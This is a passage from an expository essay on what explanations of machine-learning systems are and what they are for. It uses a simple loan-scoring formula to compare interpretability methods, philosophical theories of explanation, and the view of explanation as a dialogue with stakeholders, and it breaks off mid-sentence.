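# What an explanation of a machine-learning system is, and what it is for

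## Decisions made by learned systems, and the request to explain them

Explainable machine learning, often called explainable AI or XAI, is research that tries to help people understand how a machine-learning model behaves and why it produces its outputs. Demand for explanations comes from settings where these models affect people's lives. Lenders use them to estimate who will default, judges consult them on bail, doctors get suggested diagnoses from them, and employers use them to filter job applicants. Researchers have built many methods for answering people who ask why a model produced a given output, but in *Position*, a critique of the field's foundations, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) find no consensus even on what constitutes an explanation.

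### How a model comes about, and why people cannot read it

A machine-learning model is a function that turns an input into a prediction or a decision. In supervised learning, the usual setting in this literature, developers collect past cases with known inputs and outcomes, such as the details of several thousand borrowers and whether each one repaid. They choose a general form for the function, with adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, then adjusts the parameters, usually in many small steps, until the predictions on the past cases come close to the recorded outcomes. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the lender applies the function to new borrowers.

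Training of this kind evaluates only predictions. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) separates the "what" of a problem (the relation between input and outcome) from the "how" (the cues on which a prediction rests), and ordinary training does not specify the "how". The book's example is a network that learns to recognise cars from photographs. If most of the cars in the collection stand on a highway, the network may rely on the highway. It will still do well on test photographs from the same collection, so accuracy alone would not reveal this reliance, but it may fail on a car in a field.

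The model is also only one part of what an applicant deals with. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) uses "machine learning system" for the model (or several models) together with the training data, the interface and the documentation. The wider term is useful because a decision can go wrong outside the model. A clerk might type an applicant's income into the wrong box, or the lender's records might leave out everyone who recently moved to the country. Someone who inspected only the parameters would not find either problem.

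The difficulty of seeing into these systems is usually called opacity. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine thinks* distinguishes three forms of it: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy among the public, and opacity that comes from the character and scale of the algorithms themselves. A company could end its secrecy by publishing its parameters, and statistics courses would reduce the illiteracy, but the third form would remain. SBS's *City-Sized Minds* (2026) estimates that a model with 200 billion parameters, printed in 14-point type, would cover roughly 46 square miles. A person could read these exact numbers for years without learning why the network turned someone down, because each parameter in a large network only sets the strength of one connection among billions, and its effect on the output depends on the values of a great many others.

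### One refusal, three correct explanations

A model small enough to escape that problem makes a useful test case. Imagine a lender that scores applicants as follows, with income in thousands of pounds:

Score = 0.04 × income − 0.5 × missed payments

The lender approves anyone who scores 1.0 or more. An applicant with an income of 30 and one missed payment scores 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, and the lender refuses. The applicant asks why. The lender could give at least three kinds of answer:

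- The formula itself, with the cut-off and the applicant's own figures filled in.
- An attribution, which divides the credit or blame for an output among the things that went into it. This needs a point of comparison. A reference applicant with an income of 40 and no missed payments scores 1.6, so the refused applicant falls short of the reference by 0.9. Of that gap, −0.4 comes from the lower income and −0.5 from the missed payment.
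- A counterfactual explanation, which states what change to the input would have changed the decision. There are two simple ones here: an income of 37.5 would have brought approval, and so would a record with no missed payments.

All of these are correct, but they give different information. The formula covers every possible applicant without singling out anything about this one. The attribution makes the missed payment the bigger factor, but only against that reference. Against someone who earns 50 and has missed no payments (score 2.0), the gap of −1.3 splits into −0.8 for income and −0.5 for the missed payment, which makes income the bigger factor. The counterfactuals show that either change would have been enough, but they don't rank the two factors. An applicant who knew only the counterfactuals could not work out how the lender would treat someone with two missed payments and an income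 of 45.

### What the methods return when the model is large

Anyone can work out all of these answers on paper for a two-parameter model, but each kind of answer is a separate research problem for a large network.

Attribution methods return a number for each input feature, or, for an image, a saliency map that marks the regions where a change would most affect the output. The main difficulty is that features can interact, which the loan formula doesn't show because its terms simply add up. Suppose the lender also took off a further 0.2 whenever an applicant had both a missed payment and an income below 35. The refused applicant would then score 0.5, which is 1.1 below the reference. If the income is lowered first and the missed payment added second, their shares are −0.4 and −0.7. In the opposite order, they are −0.6 and −0.5. Nothing in the model determines which order is right. The Shapley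 value, a popular method from game theory, averages over all the orders, giving −0.5 for income and −0.6 for the missed payment, but this is only one possible convention. Large networks contain many such interactions. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, about 71% reported using feature attribution, and together they named 16 techniques. Attributions can also be very local. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) warned that moving a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map.

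Counterfactual methods search for a small change to the input that flips the decision, and return the changed input. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite them as a case where researchers did state a precise objective. The answer can still be useless, for instance if the change that would have brought approval is a different age. Lipton describes image classifiers that give a wrong answer after an alteration too slight for a person to see. For such a classifier, the smallest change that flips the output may be noise from which nobody could learn anything. The designer of the method therefore has to decide which changes count, using criteria from outside the model.

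Example-based methods explain an output by pointing to other cases. A network converts each input into an internal list of numbers, and one technique finds the past cases whose lists are closest. The explanation is then that the network classified this tumour as malignant because it represents the tumour similarly to these other tumours. Another technique, data attribution, estimates how much particular training cases influenced the output. The two techniques can select different cases. In the loan example, the nearest case might be another applicant with an income of 31 and one missed payment, while the influential ones might be a few defaulters whose records raised the penalty for a missed payment to 0.5.

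Internal methods, known as mechanistic interpretability, describe a network's parts and what they compute. Researchers first hoped to match each simulated neuron with one concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a layman's account, explains how that hope failed and how researchers turned in 2023 to "features", combinations of neurons that seemed to represent a concept. By 2024–2025, different teams were getting different maps of the same network, and a feature that researchers had labelled "God" responded to almost any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no evident connection.

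Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to establish the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the evidence. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the exact percentages depend on what one counts as a single thing. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata counts too generously, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

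Even if Cammarata is right, the result is a very long list of parts. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and it is tiny by current standards. Someone would still have to work out which neurons mattered to a given output and how they acted together. A follow-up from Goodfire may shorten the list somewhat. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) relays Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's loss (its measure of error) by only 2.9%. This is encouraging because one may need to examine less of the network, but it is still far from explaining any particular decision.

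### Models that people can read from the start

All of the methods above can supply post-hoc explanations, which are produced after training for a model that people cannot read directly. The alternative is a model that is readable by design, such as the loan formula, with explicit decision logic and few enough parts for a person to follow. Real lenders have also used readable models. In a technical report cited by Lipton, FICO, the American credit-scoring company, gives interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum much like the loan formula and converts it into a probability.

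Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer readable models wherever they are feasible, but add that nobody knows how to build a readable language model. A readable model may also predict less accurately on some tasks, whereas a post-hoc method leaves the original model and its accuracy unchanged. Even a model with a simple mathematical form can be hard to read. Lipton points out that a linear formula with thousands of terms, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to understand than a compact neural network. The weights of a linear formula can also mislead. For example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy and weakened immunity.

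### Faithfulness and plausibility

In the loan example, the formula is both the model and the explanation. A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and can be wrong about it. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the output. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces the person who receives it, whether or not it is faithful. If the lender told the applicant in a letter that it had refused the loan because of frequent changes of address, many people would believe it, but the explanation would be unfaithful because the formula doesn't use addresses.

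Developers can easily build the same gap into a machine by accident. Lipton describes a project in which one model learned to choose actions and another learned to put the strategy into words, using human players' own explanations as the training target. The second model's explanations could sound right to a person and still bear no relation to how the first model chose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several kinds of method, including feature attribution and some causal analyses, can produce plausible-looking explanations for networks whose parameters are random and which have therefore learned nothing to explain. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "significant" responses, because the standard analysis did not correct for the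 number of comparisons it made.

Faithfulness is harder to check than to define. Researchers randomise the model and see whether the explanation changes, alter the inputs that the explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes, or retrain the model without those inputs. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that a method can pass one of these tests and fail another. They regard faithfulness as usually necessary but rarely sufficient. A saliency map may correctly highlight a lesion that the radiologist has already found in a mammogram, without helping with the diagnosis.

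### Three words with several meanings

Researchers have never settled on a vocabulary. Lipton complained in 2016 that papers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition nobody had written down or the term was ill-defined, and his reading of the literature suggested that it was ill-defined. He used "interpretability" as an umbrella term for "transparency", which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else can be learned from it.

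Other researchers define these terms differently. For Tomsett and colleagues, "explainability" is the degree to which a system can clarify the causes of its outputs, "transparency" is how much information it provides about its workings and training data, and "interpretability" is how far a particular person understands that information and can use it. The 46 square miles of paper would add to a model's transparency on these definitions, but would add very little on Lipton's, which require some grasp of the mechanism. A loan formula that the lender kept secret would be transparent in Lipton's sense but not interpretable to the applicant in Tomsett's. Moshkovitz and colleagues use "interpretable" only for models that are readable by design and "explainability" for post-hoc methods, so mechanistic interpretability is part of explainability on their usage.

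More consistent terminology would help, but much of the confusion probably arises because writers leave open what an explanation of a machine-learning system is and what it is for, that is, what a stakeholder such as the refused applicant wants to do with it. Moshkovitz and colleagues report that only 11% of papers in this literature formally define their aim.

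## What counts as an explanation

The refused applicant's question begins with "why", and many philosophers hold that an explanation is an answer to such a question. On this view, an explanation is something a person can say or write down. Philosophers disagree about what the answer has to contain, and most of their disagreements also apply to machine learning.

### Deriving the refusal from a rule

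*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) describes explaining as answering the question "why?" rather than only "what?". In the form Hempel later gave it in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962), their account treats an explanation as a valid argument whose premises are general laws and statements of particular facts, and whose conclusion describes the event in question. The loan example fits this pattern well. The general premise is the lender's rule (the formula and the cut-off of 1.0), the particular facts are an income of 30 and one missed payment, and the conclusion is that the applicant scores 0.7 and the lender refuses. Anyone who had known the premises beforehand could have predicted the refusal.

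The best-known objection concerns a flagpole. One can derive the length of its shadow from the height of the pole, the position of the sun and the laws of optics, and this seems to explain the shadow. But one can also derive the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, and the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. The lender's formula can also be solved for income. Given a score of 0.7 and one missed payment, the income must be (0.7 + 0.5) ÷ 0.04 = 30, or £30,000. This is a valid derivation from a general rule and two facts, but the score does not explain why the applicant earns that amount.

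A valid argument can also contain irrelevant premises. For example, the lender refuses everyone who has an income of 30, one missed payment and a red car. It follows that an applicant who meets all three conditions will be refused, although the car has nothing to do with the decision. Finally, the account must distinguish laws from generalisations that merely happen to be true. Wesley Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, counts this among the account's most vexing problems. It is probably less troublesome for a learned model than for nature, because the model's function determines what the decision would be even for people who never apply.

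### Information about causes

In *Causal Explanation*, David Lewis avoids the flagpole problem by arguing that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. The income helped produce the score, not the reverse, so only the derivation of the score from the income explains anything. The information can be partial: "You missed a payment" names one of several causes, and Lewis accepted answers that provide even less, such as that the applicant's age played no part.

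The difficulty is that causal histories are enormous. The history of this refusal includes the missed payment, but also the past defaulters in the training data, the electricity supply to the lender's computer and the applicant's birth. A lender who cited the applicant's birth as the reason for the refusal would be giving true information about that history. Lewis could reply that this is a useless explanation but still an explanation. We would then need another way to distinguish useful explanations from useless ones.

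His account also covers only particular events. Suppose a journalist asks why the lender never approves anyone with an income below 25. An income of 25 contributes exactly 1.0, so anyone who earns less falls short even with a perfect record. This answer explains the model's general behaviour by arithmetic, without citing any earlier event.

### Answers that depend on the contrast

Lewis distinguished plain why-questions from contrastive ones, which ask why one thing happened rather than another. Bas van Fraassen made the contrast part of every why-question in his 1980 book *The Scientific Image*. For him a why-question has three parts:

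- A topic, which is the statement that the question asks about.
- A contrast class, which contains the topic and the alternatives to it.
- A relevance relation, which fixes what sort of fact would count as an answer.

An answer has the form "this, in contrast to those, because A". The answer is correct only if the topic ("this") is true, the alternatives ("those") are false, and A is both true and relevant.

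Suppose the applicant's neighbour also has an income of 30 but has missed no payments. The neighbour scores 1.2 and gets the loan. The applicant asks, "Why did the lender refuse me and not my neighbour?" The topic is that the lender refused the applicant, and the alternative is that the lender refused the neighbour. If the relevant facts are the inputs to the formula, the answer is the missed payment alone. Income contributes 1.2 to both scores, so it cannot explain the difference.

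A second neighbour, with an income of 40 and one missed payment, scores 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1 and also gets the loan. When the applicant asks the same question about this neighbour, the answer is income alone, because both of them lost 0.5 for a missed payment. The answer has changed even though the applicant and the formula have not. Both answers are correct, but a lender who gave either one in reply to the other question would not have explained the difference the applicant asked about.

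This also explains why the attribution for the refused applicant changed with the reference applicant. A reference applicant is a contrast case, the alternative implied by a why-question. The two attributions therefore answered different questions, and if a method fixes the reference without disclosing it, the stakeholder has no say in which question is answered.

The contrast does not always narrow the explanation to one difference. A third neighbour, with an income of 50 and no missed payments, scores 2.0 and differs from the applicant in both respects. Either difference would have been enough for approval. A question can also rest on a mistake. If the lender refused the neighbour too, the applicant needs to be told that.

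The relevance relation separately determines what kind of fact counts as an answer. One applicant who asks about the first neighbour may want to know which input made the difference. Another may already know this and ask why the lender penalises missed payments at all. The relevant fact is then that past borrowers who missed payments defaulted more often. Van Fraassen thought that context could even reverse the direction of explanation in the flagpole case. Someone with one missed payment might take on extra shifts until their income reaches 37.5, exactly where the score becomes 1.0. If a friend asks why they earn 37.5, the score seems a good answer. A follower of Lewis would say that the explanation is really the person's earlier wish to reach that score, which is a cause in the ordinary sense.

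Philip Kitcher and others raised the main objection to van Fraassen, that he puts no limits on the relevance relation. An astrologer could declare the position of Saturn relevant and would then have a correct answer to the applicant's question. For a machine-learning model, an obvious restriction is to count only factors on which the output actually depended. But this restriction comes from thinking about causes, as Lewis did, and not from van Fraassen's three parts.

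### Explaining as something a person does

On all three accounts, something can be an explanation even if nobody ever understands anything from it. Peter Achinstein started instead from the act of explaining. *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2021) summarises his theory as saying that to explain is to give a correct and informative answer to a question with the intention of making someone understand. What it takes to succeed depends on that person's interests and what they already know. Filling in the blank in a template does not count, because the intention is missing.

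Oddly, this means that "The missed payment made the difference" would be part of an explanation if an adviser said it to help the applicant, but not if a program inserted it into the lender's standard letter, even though the applicant might learn exactly the same thing from both. The staff who designed the letter arguably had the right intention, but they knew nothing about this applicant.

Sovrano and Vitali wanted to build software on Achinstein's theory, so they replaced the intention with something a program can do, which is to answer basic questions (why, what for, how, when) that a person might have but not ask. They added this to an IBM credit-approval system that already produced fixed explanations. In a study with more than 100 participants, the extended version was more effective than the original (p = 0.036). A single study with this p-value is modest evidence that the additional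 answers help. It does not show whether a program without intentions can explain in Achinstein's sense, and Achinstein deliberately offered no way to measure how well an answer fits a question.

### What people expect of an explanation

The philosophers mostly argued from examples. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications to find out what psychologists and other social scientists had learned about how people explain things to each other. He did this because he thought AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He defined an explanation as an answer to a why-question and identified three main features.

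Explanations are contrastive. People tend to ask why something happened when it surprises them, and they contrast it with what they expected. Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods by their features. In his table, a beetle has six legs and two eyes, while a spider has eight legs. The answer to "Why did you label this a beetle instead of a spider?" is that it has six legs. That doesn't explain why the program chose beetle instead of fly, because flies also have six legs. The only difference between the two in the table is that a fly has five eyes.

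Explanations are also selective. People rarely want the complete cause of an event, and they are good at picking one or two causes from a very long list, though cognitive biases affect their choice. A contrast settles part of that choice, so contrastive explanations are easier to produce because the explainer needs to know only what differs between the two cases. Miller adds that people find statistical generalisations unsatisfying without a cause behind them. An applicant who is told "applicants like you often default" may still want to know why those applicants default.

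Finally, explanations are social, because an explainer chooses what to say based on what the other person seems to believe. For this reason, Miller does not consider extracting and displaying a chain of causes to be an explanation. He calls it causal attribution, and thinks much of the research on explainable AI goes no further.

The evidence that people want contrastive explanations is good but not unanimous. Miller reports user studies by Lim and Dey in which "why not" questions were common. He also notes that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber reject the claim that every why-question has a hidden contrast. They think people sometimes ask why because they are curious how a fact fits into the world, and then want an unbroken causal story. The idea that people want the same kinds of explanation from machines as from each other is also an assumption, though a reasonable one.

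In practice, the bigger problem is that people leave the contrast unstated. An applicant who writes only "Why did you refuse me?" may be comparing the refusal with a neighbour's outcome, with their own approval last year, or with what would have happened if they had acted differently. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) treats explanations based on these three comparisons as separate types. According to Peter Lipton (the philosopher, not the Lipton who wrote about the mythos of interpretability), answering the obvious default question, "why refused rather than not refused?", means listing all the causes, which contrast was supposed to avoid.

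### Definitions in use in machine learning

Some machine-learning researchers have adopted Miller's definition, and others have written their own. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) reviews this literature and identifies more than a dozen near-synonyms and several circular definitions, such as that something is explainable when people can interpret it. Three alternatives to Miller's definition are clear enough to test.

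Biran and Cotton define interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Miller uses the same definition, but for him interpretability is the result he hopes an explanation will bring about, not the explanation itself.

Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Models Explanations As Interpretations of Evidence*, split an explanation into evidence and interpretation. Evidence is any objective information drawn from the model, such as its parameters. An interpretation is a function that gives this evidence a meaning. The result of applying the interpretation to the evidence is an explanation, provided it answers a user's why-question.

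Sokol and Flach define explainability as reasoning about transparent insights into a system, in light of the recipient's background knowledge, to produce understanding. The explainer or the recipient may do the reasoning, or an algorithm may do it for them.

The differences show up in hard cases. The table gives the verdict of each definition, on what seems to be its most natural reading.

| Case | Answer to a why-question | Observer understands the cause | Evidence plus interpretation | Reasoning on transparent insights |
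|---|---|---|---|---|
| A printout of all the weights | No | Only for a tiny model | No, evidence alone | No, until someone reasons from it |
| A heat map over an image | Only if it shows what differs | Depends on the viewer | Yes, if a reading comes with it | Depends on the viewer |
| The decision restated in other words | In form only | No | No | No |
| A false story that satisfies | Yes, unless answers must be true | No | Not if invented, yes if it misreads real evidence | No |
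| A true account nobody can follow | Yes | No | Yes, though a poor one | No |

The printout most easily counts as an explanation under the older philosophical accounts. The weights, the applicant's details and the network's structure together entail the output, so the printout fits Hempel's pattern if the network's function counts as a law. Lewis would also have to accept it, because it contains a great deal of information about what produced the decision. Most people would still side with the definitions that exclude it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the parallel case of a bird guidebook, which may describe a species accurately without explaining anything that interests a biologist. The problem is the printout's size rather than its format. The lender's formula is also a printout of all the weights, but it has only two, and an applicant who can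 multiply could use it to answer any of the questions about the neighbours.

A heat map is harder to classify because the answer depends largely on what accompanies it. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), a later paper by Miller, considers a picture of a bird that a classifier did not label as a magpie. Highlighting the beak, feathers, wings and feet explains this badly, since magpies have all of these too. The viewer needs to see a difference, such as the magpie's white colouring. Rizzo and colleagues would count the map as an explanation once someone attaches a claim to it, such as that the bright regions influenced the prediction most. The developers of Grad-CAM, a popular method for producing such maps, tested this claim by covering up parts of the image. The corresponding claim about attention weights (numbers inside a language model that seem to show which words influence its output)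 was just as natural, but according to Rizzo and colleagues, later research disproved it.

"We refused you because you did not meet our criteria" is phrased as an answer but only repeats the outcome. Judged by its content, it fails all the definitions, though for different reasons. It names no difference between the applicant and the neighbour except that one succeeded, and it tells the applicant nothing about the system's workings that they could reason about. "Your score was 0.7 and the cut-off is 1.0" is a borderline case. It names a cause and rules out the possibility that a clerk ignored the score, but most applicants would then ask why the score was 0.7.

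The definitions disagree more sharply about the false story. The invented letter about frequent changes of address answers the applicant's question and may satisfy them completely. Whether an explanation must be true is partly a question about knowledge, and defining an explanation simply as an answer does not settle it. Miller himself remarks that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the explainer wants the recipient to trust the system. Separating evidence from interpretation helps here. The letter fails because it has no evidence behind it, whereas someone who misreads real attention weights has produced a plausible but unfaithful explanation. The second case seems closer to what usually goes wrong in research, where few people make things up.

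*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) gives an example of a true account that its audience cannot follow. A car's navigation system takes the driver off the freeway and straight back on because it has received a message about an accident. The message log contains the reason, but an ordinary driver could not make sense of it and would be better served by a symbol on the map. An engineer might be happy with the log, so whether an account can be followed depends on who is reading it. Sokol and Flach suggest a similar remedy for decision trees that are too large to read. An algorithm can find a neighbouring branch with a different outcome and report only where the two differ, which turns the unreadable account into a contrastive answer.

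The why-question definition appears to be the best starting point, because anyone can check whether an answer identifies a difference between the case and its contrast. To handle the last two cases, the definition also needs a requirement that the answer be true of the system and some requirement that the recipient can understand it.

### Why "understanding" does not end the matter

Bohlender and Köhl make the second addition the whole definition. For them, something is an explanation for a target group if processing it makes any representative member of that group understand the thing in question. This handles most of the hard cases correctly, excluding the printout, the restated decision and the unreadable log. They add that a faithful explanation must carry real information, which excludes the made-up story.

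They also anticipate the objection that they have merely swapped one unclear word for another. They concede that their characterisation "shifts the elusiveness" to understanding, but consider understanding more tangible, since psychologists study it and engineers have a working sense of what it is to understand a system. This is a fair reply as far as it goes, because people can run experiments on understanding. But someone still has to decide what the experiments should measure, and that decision raises the old disagreements again.

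A recipient's own report of understanding is not enough to show that an explanation has worked, because people can feel that they understand something when they do not. Sokol and Flach, citing work by Bell and colleagues, report that non-experts who look at a decision tree tend to assume that the feature at the top is the most important one. The tree shows them the model accurately, but they draw a false conclusion from it, possibly with great confidence. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023) uses the same mistake to argue that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for comprehension.

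Practical success is a better test, but it can also mislead. Bohlender and Köhl suggest checking whether an engineer can fix a bug after receiving an explanation of it, but point out that an engineer who was simply handed the fix would pass without understanding the bug. Sokol and Flach raise the same worry about a student who memorises a textbook and passes the exam but cannot solve a related problem.

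Sokol and Flach borrow a distinction between functional understanding, which is enough to operate something, and structural understanding, which covers how and why it works. A person can know that a switch turns on the light without knowing anything about circuits. Similarly, an applicant with the lender's formula can calculate that an income of 45 and two missed payments give 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8, and so another refusal, but may not know why the formula subtracts 0.5 for each missed payment and not 0.2. The formula explains the refusal by a functional standard, but only partly by a structural one.

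A definition of explanation could require less. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four definitions, three of which mention understanding or making something understandable, while the fourth mentions making it interpretable. The paper then defines an explanation as information that contributes to understanding, relative to a context and a goal. This is more realistic, since a single answer rarely clears up everything, but the condition is easy to meet. Telling the applicant that the lender uses a formula contributes something to understanding, and showing a single page of the weights to a patient expert might too.

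Bohlender and Köhl leave each field of application to define what understanding means for its own audience. Until a field does, two research groups can adopt the same definition of explanation, give the same applicant the same formula, and still disagree about whether it explains the refusal.

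## Explanation as an exchange between a stakeholder and a system

*Explanation for Whom?*, a 2026 conference paper, starts from the case of a developer and a regulator who read the same attribution plot and disagree about whether it explains anything. It argues that the usual standards for explanations, such as faithfulness, describe how the plot relates to the model but barely address the question a person wants answered. If that is right, a definition of explanation should cover the exchange between the person and the system as well as the plot.

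One definition of an explanation is an exchange in which a stakeholder extracts knowledge from a system. A stakeholder is anyone who asks for an explanation, receives one or is affected by the system's decisions. This working definition has no canonical source, but all its parts have precedents.

### What the definition requires

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) suggests treating the production of explanations as an interactive process that involves at least an inquirer and the model or system. Other people can take part, such as a clerk who reads an applicant's file over the phone. The explainer can also be a different machine. Leue and colleagues, for example, describe a smart-home app that explains what a smart coffee machine is doing. The system being explained therefore doesn't have to deliver the explanation, but the knowledge in it has to come from that system.

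The exchange also requires the stakeholder to supply a question, ideally with its contrast case, and the system to supply an output, a formula, an attribution or other material that bears on the question. The stakeholder may later give some sign of what they have misunderstood.

The word "extract" has a precedent in *Definitions, Methods, and Applications in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019), which defines interpretable machine learning as the extraction of relevant knowledge from a model. The word implies that the account should have been different if the lender had used a different formula. The invented letter about changes of address fails this test, because the lender could have sent it whatever the formula was. Methods that give equally convincing explanations for trained networks and random ones also fail.

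Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, define an "interpretability method" as anything that extracts insights into a mechanism of the system. An explanation must also communicate these insights to stakeholders in understandable terms. They give the example of SHAP, a popular tool for computing Shapley values. Computing the values is an interpretability method, and it becomes an explanation when someone plots them and tells people how to read the plot. In the loan example, the applicant learns little from the extracted values, −0.4 and −0.5, until someone adds that these are points lost against a particular reference applicant. Calderon and Reichart say that most research on language-processing systems concerns extraction and neglects communication.

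Finally, the stakeholder must end up with knowledge. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) describes opacity as a lack of knowledge, so a system can be opaque to one person and not to another. Knowledge has to be true, so a false explanation doesn't count even if the stakeholder finds it satisfying. Knowledge is also easier to define than understanding, because an applicant can know that the missed payment made the difference without grasping the whole formula.

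Practitioners have come up with similar ingredients. Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*, report on a day-long workshop with 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers, who met in small groups and tried to agree on what explainability means. One group's answer was that explainability is for a particular stakeholder with a chosen goal, and aims to bring that person's mental model closer to the model's behaviour. All the definitions included four notions:

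- Context, the scenario in which an organisation uses the model.
- Stakeholders, both the people whom the model affects and those with an interest in explaining it.
- Interaction, the goal that the model and its explanation serve.
- Summary, the idea that an explanation should compress the model into digestible chunks.

The workshop report uses "interaction" for a goal, so the word is weak support for defining explanation as an exchange. Better support comes from a participant who said that front-line officials want to question a model about its reasoning and correct it. The working definition doesn't mention summary, but it hardly needs to, since nobody could get much knowledge from an uncompressed printout of a large network.

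### From reasoning traces to dialogue

The idea that explanation involves two parties is older than most of the methods that now need explaining. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers built expert systems, which reasoned with explicit rules obtained from specialists. One of the best known, MYCIN, advised doctors on treating infections. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, traces MYCIN's explanations to a debugging aid that printed the current rule in English. The developers then added a record of the rules used and two commands, WHY and HOW. When MYCIN asked a question, the user could reply WHY to see the chain of rules that had led to it. HOW showed the rules behind a conclusion.

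These traces were faithful, because they reported the program's actual deductions. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, judges them helpful to engineers debugging the rules but of limited value to most users. They listed arithmetic operations, repeated themselves, and gave minute detail when the user wanted an overview. They also were not adapted to what the user already knew.

Traces were especially bad at explaining why something had not happened, as in "Why didn't the lender approve me?", because they recorded only the rules that fired. Adding the rules that failed would not have been enough. As Gilbert points out, there are indefinitely many reasons why a program did not reach some conclusion, and the program needs a criterion of relevance to choose among them.

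Some of what users wanted was not in the rules. MYCIN had a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under seven. The drug discolours young children's teeth, but the rule did not include this reason, so no trace could reveal it. William Clancey encountered this problem when he tried to turn MYCIN's rules into a tutoring program. The loan formula similarly contains the penalty of 0.5 but not the defaulters whose records produced it, which is a good reason for the definition to mention the system rather than only the model.

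Researchers first tried to tailor the traces. BLAH, a program from 1980, kept a list of what the user presumably knew and deleted those items from its explanations. Gilbert doubted that tailoring could achieve much, because a typical session reveals too little about the user. He proposed that an explanation is a "jointly negotiated, emergent feature of a dialogue" between system and user. This is probably the closest early statement of the exchange view, although it describes negotiation rather than the extraction of knowledge.

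Gilbert's evidence on whether users wanted such dialogues was mixed. People often explained things to each other in conversation, but they seldom asked computers for explanations, even in experiments where a hidden human played the part of the computer. He suggested that this was because they did not expect useful answers. That is plausible, but people may also want less explanation from machines than researchers assume.

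### Explaining as joint work

Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation as a Social Practice*, give negotiation a larger role. They object to the assumption that a stakeholder arrives with a fixed gap in their knowledge, which the explainer then fills. In their example, an algorithm advises a job-seeker to take a very unusual combination of training courses. The job-seeker might want to know the reasons for the advice or how to deal with it, and which of these they want may become clear only during the conversation.

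The refused applicant's conversation could go the same way. The lender's adviser says that the missed payment made the difference, and the applicant replies that a neighbour also missed a payment and still got a loan. The adviser now has to explain a different contrast, the one between the applicant and the neighbour. If the applicant then asks why the formula subtracts as much as 0.5 for a missed payment, the adviser has to talk about the past borrowers instead of the formula.

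Rohlfing and colleagues divide the explainer's work into monitoring (watching for signs of what the other person has understood) and scaffolding (giving temporary help at the right level). In their formal sketch, the explainer can't observe the recipient's understanding at time *t* directly, so the explainer estimates it, as *M*(*t*), from what the recipient says and does. The goal, *G*(*t*), is what the recipient should come to understand, and it can change along the way. Each step of the explanation responds to the difference between *M*(*t*) and *G*(*t*). For example, the applicant might say, "So one missed payment means automatic refusal." The adviser then lowers the estimate of the applicant's understanding and adds that someone with one missed payment gets approval at an income of 37.5.

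This account is more a framework than an empirical finding. Rohlfing and colleagues cite an experiment by Clark and Krych in which pairs who could not monitor each other made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. But they note that such results still need to be checked for explanatory dialogue, and they acknowledge a lack of evidence about which kinds of scaffolding work there. The sketch also leaves open how a program would calculate the difference between *G* and *M*.

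They would probably find "extract" too one-sided, since they think even Miller's "knowledge transfer" covers only part of explaining. In their view, the two parties construct the thing to be explained as they talk. This seems right about the question but not about the answer. The conversation determined which neighbour the applicant was asking about. But the formula had already settled whether a clean record would have brought approval, so an adviser who negotiated over that would no longer be explaining the refusal.

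*Position: Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem* (Ayonrinde, 2025) raises a harder case, in which an AI system represents things for which its human interpreter has no concept. The paper proposes using the system's representations to teach people new concepts, either before or during an explanation. The aim is still extraction, but the stakeholder may have to learn the relevant concepts first.

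### How much the stakeholder gains

If an explanation gives someone knowledge, it would be useful to measure how much. Jung and Nardelli propose a measure in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning* (2020). Write *ŷ* for the model's prediction, *e* for the explanation and *u* for what the user already knows. They look for explanations that maximise the conditional mutual information:

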